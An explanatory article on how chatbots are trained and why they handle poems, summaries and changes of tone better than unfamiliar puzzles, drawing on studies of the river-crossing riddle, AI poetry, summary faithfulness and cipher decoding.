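# Why chatbots write and summarise well but stumble on unfamiliar reasoning: the role of training data and reinforcement learning

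## How is a chatbot trained, and what counts as novel reasoning?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary written language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made chatbots famous, and other examples include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text and then tuned for conversation.

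Between 2022 and 2024, a chatbot could write a passable poem about a dishwasher, cut a report down to five lines, or turn an angry letter into a polite one, yet fail at a puzzle that a child could solve. HackerNoon's *Here's How to Prove AI Is Not Creative*, an undated essay from the time of the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, reports that chatbots would put an answer into German or into a haiku on request, but that all four tested failed a famous riddle when one condition was changed. Since then, models that write out long working before they answer have come to solve many of the puzzles that the 2024 systems failed, and readers have grown more critical of machine-written verse.

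### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write anything, even a whole sonnet, it picks a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, explains this process.

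Training uses the same prediction, but on text that already exists, so the right answer is always to hand: it is whatever token actually came next. Researchers call the measure of error the loss. It is minus the sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to each actual next token:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on all the tokens before it. Suppose the text so far is "The farmer rowed" and the next two words are "the boat", each of them one token. If the model gave "the" a probability of 0.5 and then "boat" a probability of 0.8, the loss on the two words is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8$, or about 0.92. If the text had continued with "the piano" instead, and the model had given "piano" a probability of 0.001, the loss would have been about 7.6. After each batch of text, the training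 program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the loss. Over many batches, the model learns to give higher probabilities to the words people are likely to write next.

The loss formula counts a token as right if it came next in the text, whether or not the text is true or its argument valid. A model can reach a low loss on the printed solution to a famous riddle either by memorising the solution or by using an internal procedure that would also solve other riddles, and the loss on that text is the same either way. Much of the later dispute about whether chatbots reason starts from this ambiguity.

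### What each stage of training learns from

The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes it as knowing a great deal but being able to do almost nothing with it on command. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that base models treat an instruction as text to continue. Given "Write a poem about rain", a base model might well continue with "Write a poem about snow", since lists of school exercises look like that.

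All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, hired workers wrote many of these answers. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the text is now a request followed by a good reply. It learns to respond to the question, follow the stated format and stop when done.

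Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, doesn't need a person to write the answer first. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and its scores are used to train the chatbot. This can make people like a chatbot's answers much more. Türkoğlu recounts that the workers who judged InstructGPT preferred its answers, from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

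Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces judgments of taste with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final number matches the known answer to a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, come largely from this kind of training. Of all the training signals, only this one depends directly on whether an answer is correct. It is also the hardest to apply to a poem, and in September 2025 *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* still described RLVR as largely confined to formal settings.

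At first, pretraining used far more computation than the later stages of training. For the largest InstructGPT models, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. Post-training therefore used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. These figures leave out the cost of the human judgements and predate reasoning models, so they don't show how a company divides its budget in 2026. They do make it plausible that the chatbots people used in 2022 and 2023 got most of their knowledge from pretraining, while the later stages shaped how they used it.

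*What Broke & Why* makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts the model already makes, because an attempt that never occurs can't be rewarded. This is hard to deny for a single training step. Researchers disagree about whether it also limits what a model can learn over thousands of steps, as new attempts build on rewarded ones.

In practice, training is less orderly than this sequence. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies repeatedly update their preference data and reward models, so RLHF is seldom a single pass. Developers of reasoning models often skip preference tuning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on example answers.

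### Four grades of novelty

If a chatbot learns first from existing text, the natural suspicion is that it can only give that text back. This is too crude, because an answer can be new in several ways. Four grades are worth separating:

- **A text repeated word for word.** The model reproduces something specific from its training data, such as a Shakespeare sonnet or the published answer to a test question. The usual term is memorisation.
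- **A known template with new content.** The training data hold many examples of a form or procedure, and the model fills it with fresh details. This is a trained-on pattern.
- **Known procedures in a new combination.** Every step is familiar, but no source shows the steps joined in the way that the problem requires.
- **A method found in no source.** The model has to devise the procedure itself.

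Reasoning counts as novel when a problem requires combining methods in a new way. For other problems, the training data already contain a suitable method, and the model only has to recognise it and apply it correctly, though this can still be difficult.

A chatbot asked for a sonnet about a tax return may write a poem in which no line has been written before. The poem's plan, however, is centuries old: fourteen lines, a regular metre, one of a few rhyme schemes, and a turn of thought near the end. The training data contain a huge number of poems built to that plan, so the sonnet is a known template with new content. It can still be a good sonnet, and most human sonnets also follow a known template. A poet who invents a form, or finds a way of using an old one that nobody had thought of, has done something higher on the scale of novelty, but a request for "a sonnet about X" doesn't require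 that.

A summary also follows a template, and the user supplies the content. A news report's opening paragraph, a paper's abstract and a book's blurb all show how to keep the main points and drop the examples. Changing a document's tone leaves even less to decide, because the meaning stays the same and only the wording changes. Both tasks can be done with familiar methods even when the document wasn't in the training data.

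A logic puzzle can fall anywhere on the scale. If the exact puzzle was in the training data, the model can simply recall the answer. If only the names and numbers differ, it can follow the same solution as a template. If a rule changes, that solution may no longer work, and the model must combine familiar steps in a new way. Puzzles that need an entirely new method are rarer, and most people would fail them too.

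New output is different from novel reasoning, and early chatbots produced a great deal of new output. Writing an original poem required less novel reasoning than solving a puzzle the chatbot got wrong, though a user who saw both results tended to think it had managed the creative task and failed the mechanical one.

A task's grade depends on both the task and the chatbot's training data, not on how hard people find it. A chatbot may recall the proof of a difficult theorem that is in every textbook, but it has no answer to recall for a trivial question that nobody has asked before. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data of the leading chatbots, so the grade is often uncertain. There was already similar uncertainty about GPT-3. Türkoğlu notes that OpenAI's researchers showed it could perform tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, but left open whether it learned something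 unfamiliar from the examples or used them to recognise a task from training.

### The river-crossing riddle with a larger boat

The riddle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage shows the difference between recalling an answer and working one out. It goes back to a manuscript by the eighth-century scholar Alcuin, according to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *River Crossing Puzzle*. A farmer must take all three across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. Without him there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. He takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone, and takes the goat over again. *GIM* (2026), a test of mixed reasoning skills, counts the riddle among the reasoning problems that appear most heavily in training data.

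If the boat can instead carry the farmer and two items, he can take the wolf and the cabbage across, go back, and collect the goat. This takes three crossings, and he never has to bring anything back. The altered riddle is easier than the original and barely counts as a new combination of known steps. But its wording is almost identical to the original's, whose seven-step answer is all over the internet. A model that repeats that answer will get the easier riddle wrong or use more crossings than necessary.

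In 2024, the HackerNoon writer gave the two-item version to GPT-4o, Copilot, Perplexity and Claude 3.5, and all four at first confused it with the original. When told that the conditions had changed, GPT-4o left the wolf with the goat, and Copilot kept ferrying one item at a time. Perplexity's answer added a second goat, and Claude's added a second wolf. These were one person's informal trials, perhaps with a single attempt per system, so they are weak evidence of how often each would have failed.

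Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, ran a more careful version in April 2024. Their farmer has a boat with three secure compartments, so one crossing is enough. GPT-4 Turbo gave the one-crossing solution, and its answer mentioned how the boat differed from the one in the traditional puzzle. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Llama 3 70B all scored zero. The first three gave the traditional seven-crossing solution, which gets everything across safely but ignores the request for an efficient method. Claude's answer did this even though it mentioned the compartments. Llama's five-crossing answer left the goat with the cabbage, so it would have been wrong for the traditional puzzle too.

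The same study used 30 such questions. Fourteen people averaged 86%, while GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the models, averaged 38%. But the study included a question only if at least one of the chosen models got it wrong, which makes the models look worse. The test can show that a kind of error exists, and the transcripts show what it was, but the averages do not measure how well the models reasoned in general.

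Later work with a larger collection of puzzles found the same weakness, but found it shrinking. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the trivial versions, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved 87.6% and 74.2%. The gap was 56 percentage points for GPT-4o and 13 for o3, mostly because o3 did better on the trivial versions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, most models still broke down at the higher levels of progressively harder river-crossing puzzles, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro as the exceptions.

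Newer chatbots can still answer a familiar puzzle instead of the question asked. Global Nerdy's *Goats, cabbages, and wolves*, an undated blog post, describes asking ChatGPT 5 what to do when a wolf turns up at a riverside picnic with a goat and a cabbage. The question mentioned no boat and no wish to cross, but the reply began by taking the goat across the river. This is a single anecdote, though *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) offers some related evidence. Nezhurina et al. found that reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones, but scores still swung when they varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty.

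The altered riddle has lost much of its value as a test. Williams and Huckle warned in 2024 that developers might later train a model on their questions, and variants of the river crossing, with corrections, have been on public web pages since then. If a chatbot gives the three-crossing answer in 2026, the answer alone does not show whether it worked out the solution or drew on a stored one for a now-familiar puzzle.

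## How good are chatbots at poems, summaries and changes of tone?

A poem can't be marked right or wrong like a river-crossing puzzle, so researchers have mostly judged chatbots' poems by asking readers who they think wrote a poem and how much they like it.

### Poems for people who seldom read poetry

The best-known test is Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, published in November 2024. They took five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style. They kept the first five it produced for each poet, without selecting the best. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 people then read ten poems each, five by one poet and five imitations of that poet. The readers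 correctly identified whether a poem was written by a human or AI about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Most of these people had little experience with poetry. Davis (2024), replying to the study in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, repeats its findings that 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less and 66.8% were "not familiar at all" with the poet they were given. More experienced readers did not do measurably better, but there were few of them.

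In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told a third of them that a named poet had written each poem, told another third that an AI program had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote the poems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of the 230 people who were told nothing. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, this group gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. They also thought a person had written 61% of the AI poems, compared with 55% of the human poems.

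Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a person wrote a poem for each extra point they gave it on the scale of how much they liked it. Chen and colleagues cannot tell which judgment drives the other, since both came from the same reader. The labels also affected the ratings. People who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than people who saw "an AI program".

The preference for the AI poems is less impressive than it looks. The five human poems in this experiment were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while the five AI poems imitated other poets, so nobody compared a poet's work with an imitation of the same poet. Also, four of the five Chaucer poems in the full collection were in Middle English, which is hard to read for someone who reads a few poems a year.

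Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were easier to understand. In the first experiment, readers who explained their guesses complained more often that a poem didn't make sense when a human had written it. According to Smithsonian magazine, the poem they most often mistook for AI work was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire on the readers of a newspaper. In ChatGPT's imitation of Sylvia Plath, the speaker's sadness is plain: "The weight of my emotions / Is heavy on my chest."

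Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts this explanation but rejects the word "indistinguishable", because a simple rule can usually tell the two kinds of poem apart even though the readers couldn't. He looked at the form of 49 of the 50 AI poems, leaving out one that quoted the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. All but two kept to a metre of alternating stressed and unstressed syllables, and 42 consisted of four-line stanzas, most of them rhymed AABB or ABAB. His rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or in four-line stanzas with one of those rhyme schemes. It sorts about 88% of the collection correctly. Davis wrote the rule after studying the poems, which inflates that figure, but it also classed as human-written 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of verse in English.

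Most of these poems followed known templates with new content. A few were partly memorised. For example, one imitation of Dickinson begins with a whole stanza of her "Hope is the thing with feathers".

### Poems for students of literature and for a poet

ChatGPT-3.5 is now an old system, and later studies have used newer models, better-read judges or both. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged six poems each. Half the poems were by established poets and half by "Naomi Efron", an AI poet developed in a workshop. The judges thought humans had written 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems. There were only 150 judgments of each kind of poem, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell them apart. The researchers had also picked the 18 AI poems for variety, so the poems weren't a typical sample of the model's output.

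In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew English poetry labelled 57.5% of the human poems as AI, but only about 45% of the AI poems. The paper concludes that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets. Under Davis's rule, this doesn't follow, because readers can miss a difference that is plainly there.

Experts did better in a different kind of test. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers majoring in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set had one poem by a human, one by GPT-5.2 without guidance, and one by GPT-5.2 with guidance on poetic form. A poem earned two points for first place and one for second. The human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge out of a possible 80, the guided AI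 poems 45.0 and the unguided AI poems 26.2.

So these students did notice something wrong with a recent model's ordinary output. The difference between the guided poems and the human ones was not statistically significant, but five judges who agreed only moderately are too little evidence to show that the two were equal. Guidance closed most of the gap, which suggests that a chatbot's default poem is well short of the best it can write. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment with Japanese haiku that also suggests human involvement helps. Readers couldn't tell human haiku from AI haiku, and they gave the highest marks for beauty to AI haiku that a person had helped produce.

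In 2026 the poet and columnist Katha Pollitt set several chatbots a harder task by asking them for poems in her own style. She writes in The Nation's *AI Is Incapable of Poetry* that ChatGPT had given her something like a greeting-card jingle about a year earlier, but now it produced wistful free verse about a woman in a long meeting. She found the poem boring and generic, full of decorative phrases that add nothing, but thought dozens of magazines would probably publish it. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, compared folding laundry to a treaty, and its revisions got worse. Claude described a street that "does what streets do", and Pollitt questioned what that meant.

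Pollitt knew that a machine had written the poems, and she dislikes the companies involved. The effect of labels in Porter and Machery's experiment suggests that this knowledge alone would have lowered her marks. But she objects to particular phrases, which other readers can check for themselves, and some of the habits she mocks appear in more than one chatbot's work. ChatGPT's poem and Claude's both use the word "Outside" to turn to the street, and ChatGPT's line about a meeting that runs long "as meetings do" makes the same joke as Claude's line about the street. She was also judging whether a poem sounded like its supposed author, which most of Porter and Machery's readers couldn't do. Davis had found that ChatGPT-3.5 caught a poet's general mood but not the style, except for Shakespeare's sonnet form. Pollitt heard enough echoes of her own writing in ChatGPT's 2026 poem to feel unsettled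 all day, but she still didn't think it was how she writes.

### What a creativity score measures

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, January 2026) compared chatbots with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. These people wrote no poems, so the comparison does not settle how well chatbots write them. To score the task, a program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. The score is the average distance between pairs of words, so "cat" and "dog" add less to it than "cat" and "treaty".

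GPT-4 and several other models released up to June 2025 beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top-scoring half of people. The score treats each list separately, so GPT-4 lost no points for putting "microscope" in 70% of its lists.

For creative writing, the researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small model called Vicuna, all of which were old by 2026. Software again scored the texts. One measure, Divergent Semantic Integration, rises with the distance in meaning between the words of a text, and human haiku and film synopses scored higher on it than the models' did. Another measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, is higher for text with less repetition. People scored higher than the models on this measure for haiku but lower for synopses. For very short stories, the researchers compared the models only with each other.

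These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of quality. A haiku traditionally centres on an image from nature, and the human haiku strayed further from nature than most of the models' did. The researchers suggest that this may explain the higher human scores, which would mean the chatbots scored lower for following the form's conventions. The human writers in this part of the study were also probably more skilled than the general public, so the result doesn't show that an average person writes a better haiku than GPT-4.

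### Summaries of a text the user supplies

The word "hallucination" covers many different mistakes, and judging a summary requires separating two of them. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes errors of factuality, where the output conflicts with the real world, from errors of faithfulness, where it contradicts, ignores or adds to the text supplied. If a local history gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, a faithful summary repeats the wrong year. If a chatbot corrects the year from memory without saying so, its summary is unfaithful even though the year is right.

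A model's record on factual questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it summarises. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions designed to make them invent answers, many with confusing wording or a false premise. OpenAI's o3 made factual errors on more than 80% of them. The same model might do quite well when given a page of text to summarise.

Even with the text in front of them, chatbots often stretch what it says. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

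- It can drop the limits on who or what the researchers studied, so that a result about certain patients becomes a result about patients in general.
- It can change the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes what happens.
- It can turn a description into a recommendation.

According to one abstract, a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek summarised this as "a safe and effective treatment option" for them. A reader who hadn't seen the abstract would have no reason to doubt the summary.

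Peters and Chin-Yee also tried telling the chatbots not to introduce any inaccuracies. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 abstracts contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
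| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made results worse for every model here except Claude. Newer models weren't reliably better than older ones, as ChatGPT-4o and Llama show. Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries from the three Claude models they tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries from the same 100 abstracts, and the difference only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

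Peters and Chin-Yee compared the chatbots' summaries of 100 full medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the chatbots as for the experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that people might have compared less favourably if the human summaries had come from a university press office.

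Peters and Chin-Yee use a strict measure. They count "coffee does not increase" something as a broader claim than "coffee did not increase" it, though many careful writers would use the present tense without hesitation. They also did not check whether the broader claims were true. They show that chatbots change the scope of a claim without warning, which matters a great deal if the claim is about a drug.

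The models in that study date from March 2025 or earlier, but newer work still finds unsupported statements. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. All three models failed mainly by making claims that the trial record didn't support. Williams then built a system that gave the model related medical knowledge. It raised the faithfulness score by 0.013, a statistically clear but tiny improvement.

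In other tests with supplied material, error rates vary widely depending on what the user asks for. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored databases and reported what they found. The researchers checked a sample of these findings for statements that were true but unsupported by the data, like the corrected date of the bridge. The rate was zero for most models, 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

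*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models with questions about things that didn't exist. With about 32,000 tokens of documents to read, only 7 of 35 models invented an answer less than 10% of the time, and 17 did so more than a quarter of the time. At 200,000 tokens, even the best model invented an answer to 10.25% of the questions.

Neither test involves writing a summary. A request for a summary contains no trap, so the second set of figures probably understates how well chatbots write ordinary summaries. Length may still matter, though, and someone who uploads a long report should expect a worse summary than someone who pastes in a page.

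### Summaries of the news

A person who asks a chatbot about the news usually supplies no text, so the chatbot has to find sources, choose between them, condense them and say where each claim came from. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested all these steps. It was a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC and other broadcasters, 22 organisations in 18 countries altogether. In May and June 2025 they put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 answers.

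They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that covers more than factual errors. The most common significant problem was sourcing, at 31%, which includes citing a page that doesn't support the claim and giving no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini raised the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three.

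The results also varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of those about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The death toll kept changing and sources from different days gave different figures, so a chatbot could summarise an out-of-date article perfectly and still give the wrong number.

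The broadcasters have an interest in the results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work, but they did report an improvement. The EBU and BBC found that the share of the BBC's answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in the BBC's own earlier study. The tests also predate the models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the current error rate, though a better one to which parts of the job go wrong.

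### Changes of tone

Judging a change of tone takes two scores, one for whether the text has the new tone and one for whether it keeps its meaning. A rewrite can easily do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a chatbot asked to make "Refund me by Friday or I will see you in court" more polite could write "I would be grateful for a refund at your earliest convenience", which is polite but drops the deadline and the threat. "If I have not received a refund by Friday, I will have to begin court proceedings" is nearly as polite and keeps both.

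There is less evidence on changes of tone than on poems and summaries, and most of it is indirect. The poetry studies are mildly encouraging. Even ChatGPT-3.5 could make its imitations of Whitman celebratory and its imitations of Plath angry, and Davis considers imitation of style in prose one of the strongest abilities of generative AI. But the results of Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that changing the tone can also change the meaning. Several of the changes they counted look like mere changes of wording. A chatbot that turns "was associated with a lower risk" into "lowers the risk" makes the sentence plainer and friendlier, but it also turns a correlation into a causal claim. Anyone who asks for a technical letter "in simple, confident language" risks that kind of change.

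Rewriting may also flatten a writer's voice, which is harder to measure. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* included texts that AI had edited lightly or heavily. Human raters correctly classified 23% of the lightly edited texts, 30% of the heavily edited ones and 17% of the purely human ones, and the differences between the groups were not significant. These raters therefore could not reliably detect light editing. But they were looking for signs of AI, and readers who don't know an author are unlikely to notice that a favourite phrase has gone. Pollitt, who would notice such changes in her own writing, argues in her essay that AI can only make a writer more conventional, though she tested it on new poems rather than edited drafts.

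### Who can judge the result

The poem, the summary and the rewritten letter each have a different best judge. The best judge of a poem in a birthday card is the person who gets the card. Porter and Machery's results suggest that a chatbot could already satisfy many such readers in 2024. A poet or a magazine editor wants something else, and their tastes differed from ordinary readers' long before chatbots. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards described giving his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, the students praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and sneered at D. H. Lawrence and Gerard Manley Hopkins. When ordinary readers prefer an easy poem, that is good evidence that they enjoy it, but not that critics would value it.

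People who ask for a summary are often badly placed to judge its accuracy, because they want to avoid reading the original. A fluent summary that stretches a claim reads just as well as a faithful one, so only someone who checks the source can tell them apart. Separate BBC research, cited by the EBU and BBC, found that just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

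When a chatbot changes the tone of a message, the user wrote the original and knows what it should say. If the chatbot leaves out a deadline, the user can easily spot the omission and fix it in a few seconds. Small losses of the user's own voice are easier to miss, and many people wouldn't mind them in a letter to a landlord.

Part of the early contrast between chatbots' good writing and bad reasoning therefore came from how people judged the results. A weak line in a birthday poem does no harm, and few people check a summary against its source, but a solution to the river-crossing puzzle is wrong if the farmer leaves the goat alone with the cabbage.

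## Why does learning to predict text suit poems, summaries and rewriting?

Forgiving readers are part of the explanation, but learning to predict text also prepares a model better for some tasks than for others. The table gives rough judgements of how poems, summaries and rewriting compare with an unfamiliar puzzle.

| Task | Examples in the training data | Acceptable answers | Content supplied by the request | Usual effect of one slip |
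|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem on a given subject | Very many | Very many | Only the subject | A weak line |
| Summary of a supplied text | Very many | Many | All of it | Small, unless it changes a main claim |
| Change of tone | Many | Many | All of it | Small, unless it changes the meaning |
| Unfamiliar puzzle | Few or none of that kind | Usually one | The rules, but not the method | A wrong answer |

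A model picks one token at a time, so it is less likely to go wrong when several of the probable tokens would work. After "Rain fell on the", a poem can continue with "roof", "harbour" or "slates", and a model that divides its probability among the three will almost always pick a suitable word. A puzzle may allow only one correct next step, and a mistake there can spoil every step that builds on it.

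A chatbot that summarises a report or softens a letter also benefits from having the content in the request, because it can copy the names, dates and figures. A puzzle gives the chatbot the facts too, but the chatbot still has to work out how to solve it.

### How the likelihood of an answer affects accuracy

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used reasoning of this kind to make testable predictions. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. The researchers argued that the problem a system developed to solve affects whatever it does later, much as people get back pain because the human body plan evolved for life on four legs.

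A language model learns by predicting Internet text, so the researchers expected it to be more accurate when a task is common in that text, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely. They expected this even for deterministic tasks, where a fixed rule gives one correct answer and likelihood should make no difference.

The main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 possible shifts, and a person who can decode one can decode the others by counting a different number of places. But people use some shifts more often than others. The three most common in C4, a large collection of web text, are: 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 1, the obvious choice for illustrating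 the idea.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences in each cipher, giving them the size of the shift and one worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

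A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain this pattern. How often each shift appears in text explains most of it, but not all. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from C4.

The likelihood of the answer mattered as well. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the sentences whose words the researchers had replaced and shuffled. They explain this with Bayes' rule:

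$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message. The second measures how likely that answer is as text, regardless of the message. If a model has learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second can't affect the result. With imperfect learning, several answers remain possible, and the more likely text has an advantage.

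One of the test sentences ended with people building "a bridge of their owl". With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy", while "own" would become "bja". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's imperfect knowledge of the cipher makes "owl" fit "bjy" 50 times better than "own" does, but that "own" is 1,000 times more likely after "a bridge of their". Overall, "own" would then be 20 times more probable than "owl" (1,000 divided by 50). GPT-4 did write "own". It also changed a plan to collaborate with otters into one to collaborate with others. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

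GPT-4 had so little knowledge of the cipher with a shift of 10 that some of its answers were almost unrelated to the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Other tasks gave similar results. Pig Latin, in the last row below, is a children's code that moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "-ay". The researchers invented a version that adds "-uv" instead.

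| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare counterpart | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words into alphabetical order | 80% | Sort them into reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | 39% | Put it into the "-uv" version | 13% |

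Sorting numbers was a useful check because ascending and descending order appear about equally often in C4. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other, so reversing an order is not hard in itself. GPT-4 had trouble with the reversal that people rarely ask for.

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, and for the main tests they asked for answers without intermediate working. This was fair because they claimed only that some versions of the tasks are harder than others, not that models couldn't do them. A bigger limitation is that they considered only the effects of pretraining, not later tuning. That was reasonable for the models of 2023, but reasoning models have since had far more training of other kinds.

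A preference for likely text does much less harm in ordinary writing than in a cipher. Someone who asks for a polite letter wants the phrases that polite letters usually contain, and the tendency that turns "owl" into "own" also corrects typing errors. The preference can still cause trouble when the right wording is unusual, as it may be in a poem. A preference for common phrases might also explain some of the broadened claims that Peters and Chin-Yee found in chatbots' summaries, though they didn't test this.

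### Reasoning models and rare tasks

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether later training removes these effects. They repeated part of the earlier study with a September 2024 preview of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones. It joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

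o1 still did much better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. When decoding ciphers, it was right 92% of the time on the likeliest sentences and 47% on the least likely. It scored almost perfectly on the rare tasks, but harder examples showed that it still found them more difficult than the common ones. When every word in a list began with "i", so the first letter couldn't settle the order, o1 was clearly better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded likely sentences equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but did better with 13 when the sentences were less likely.

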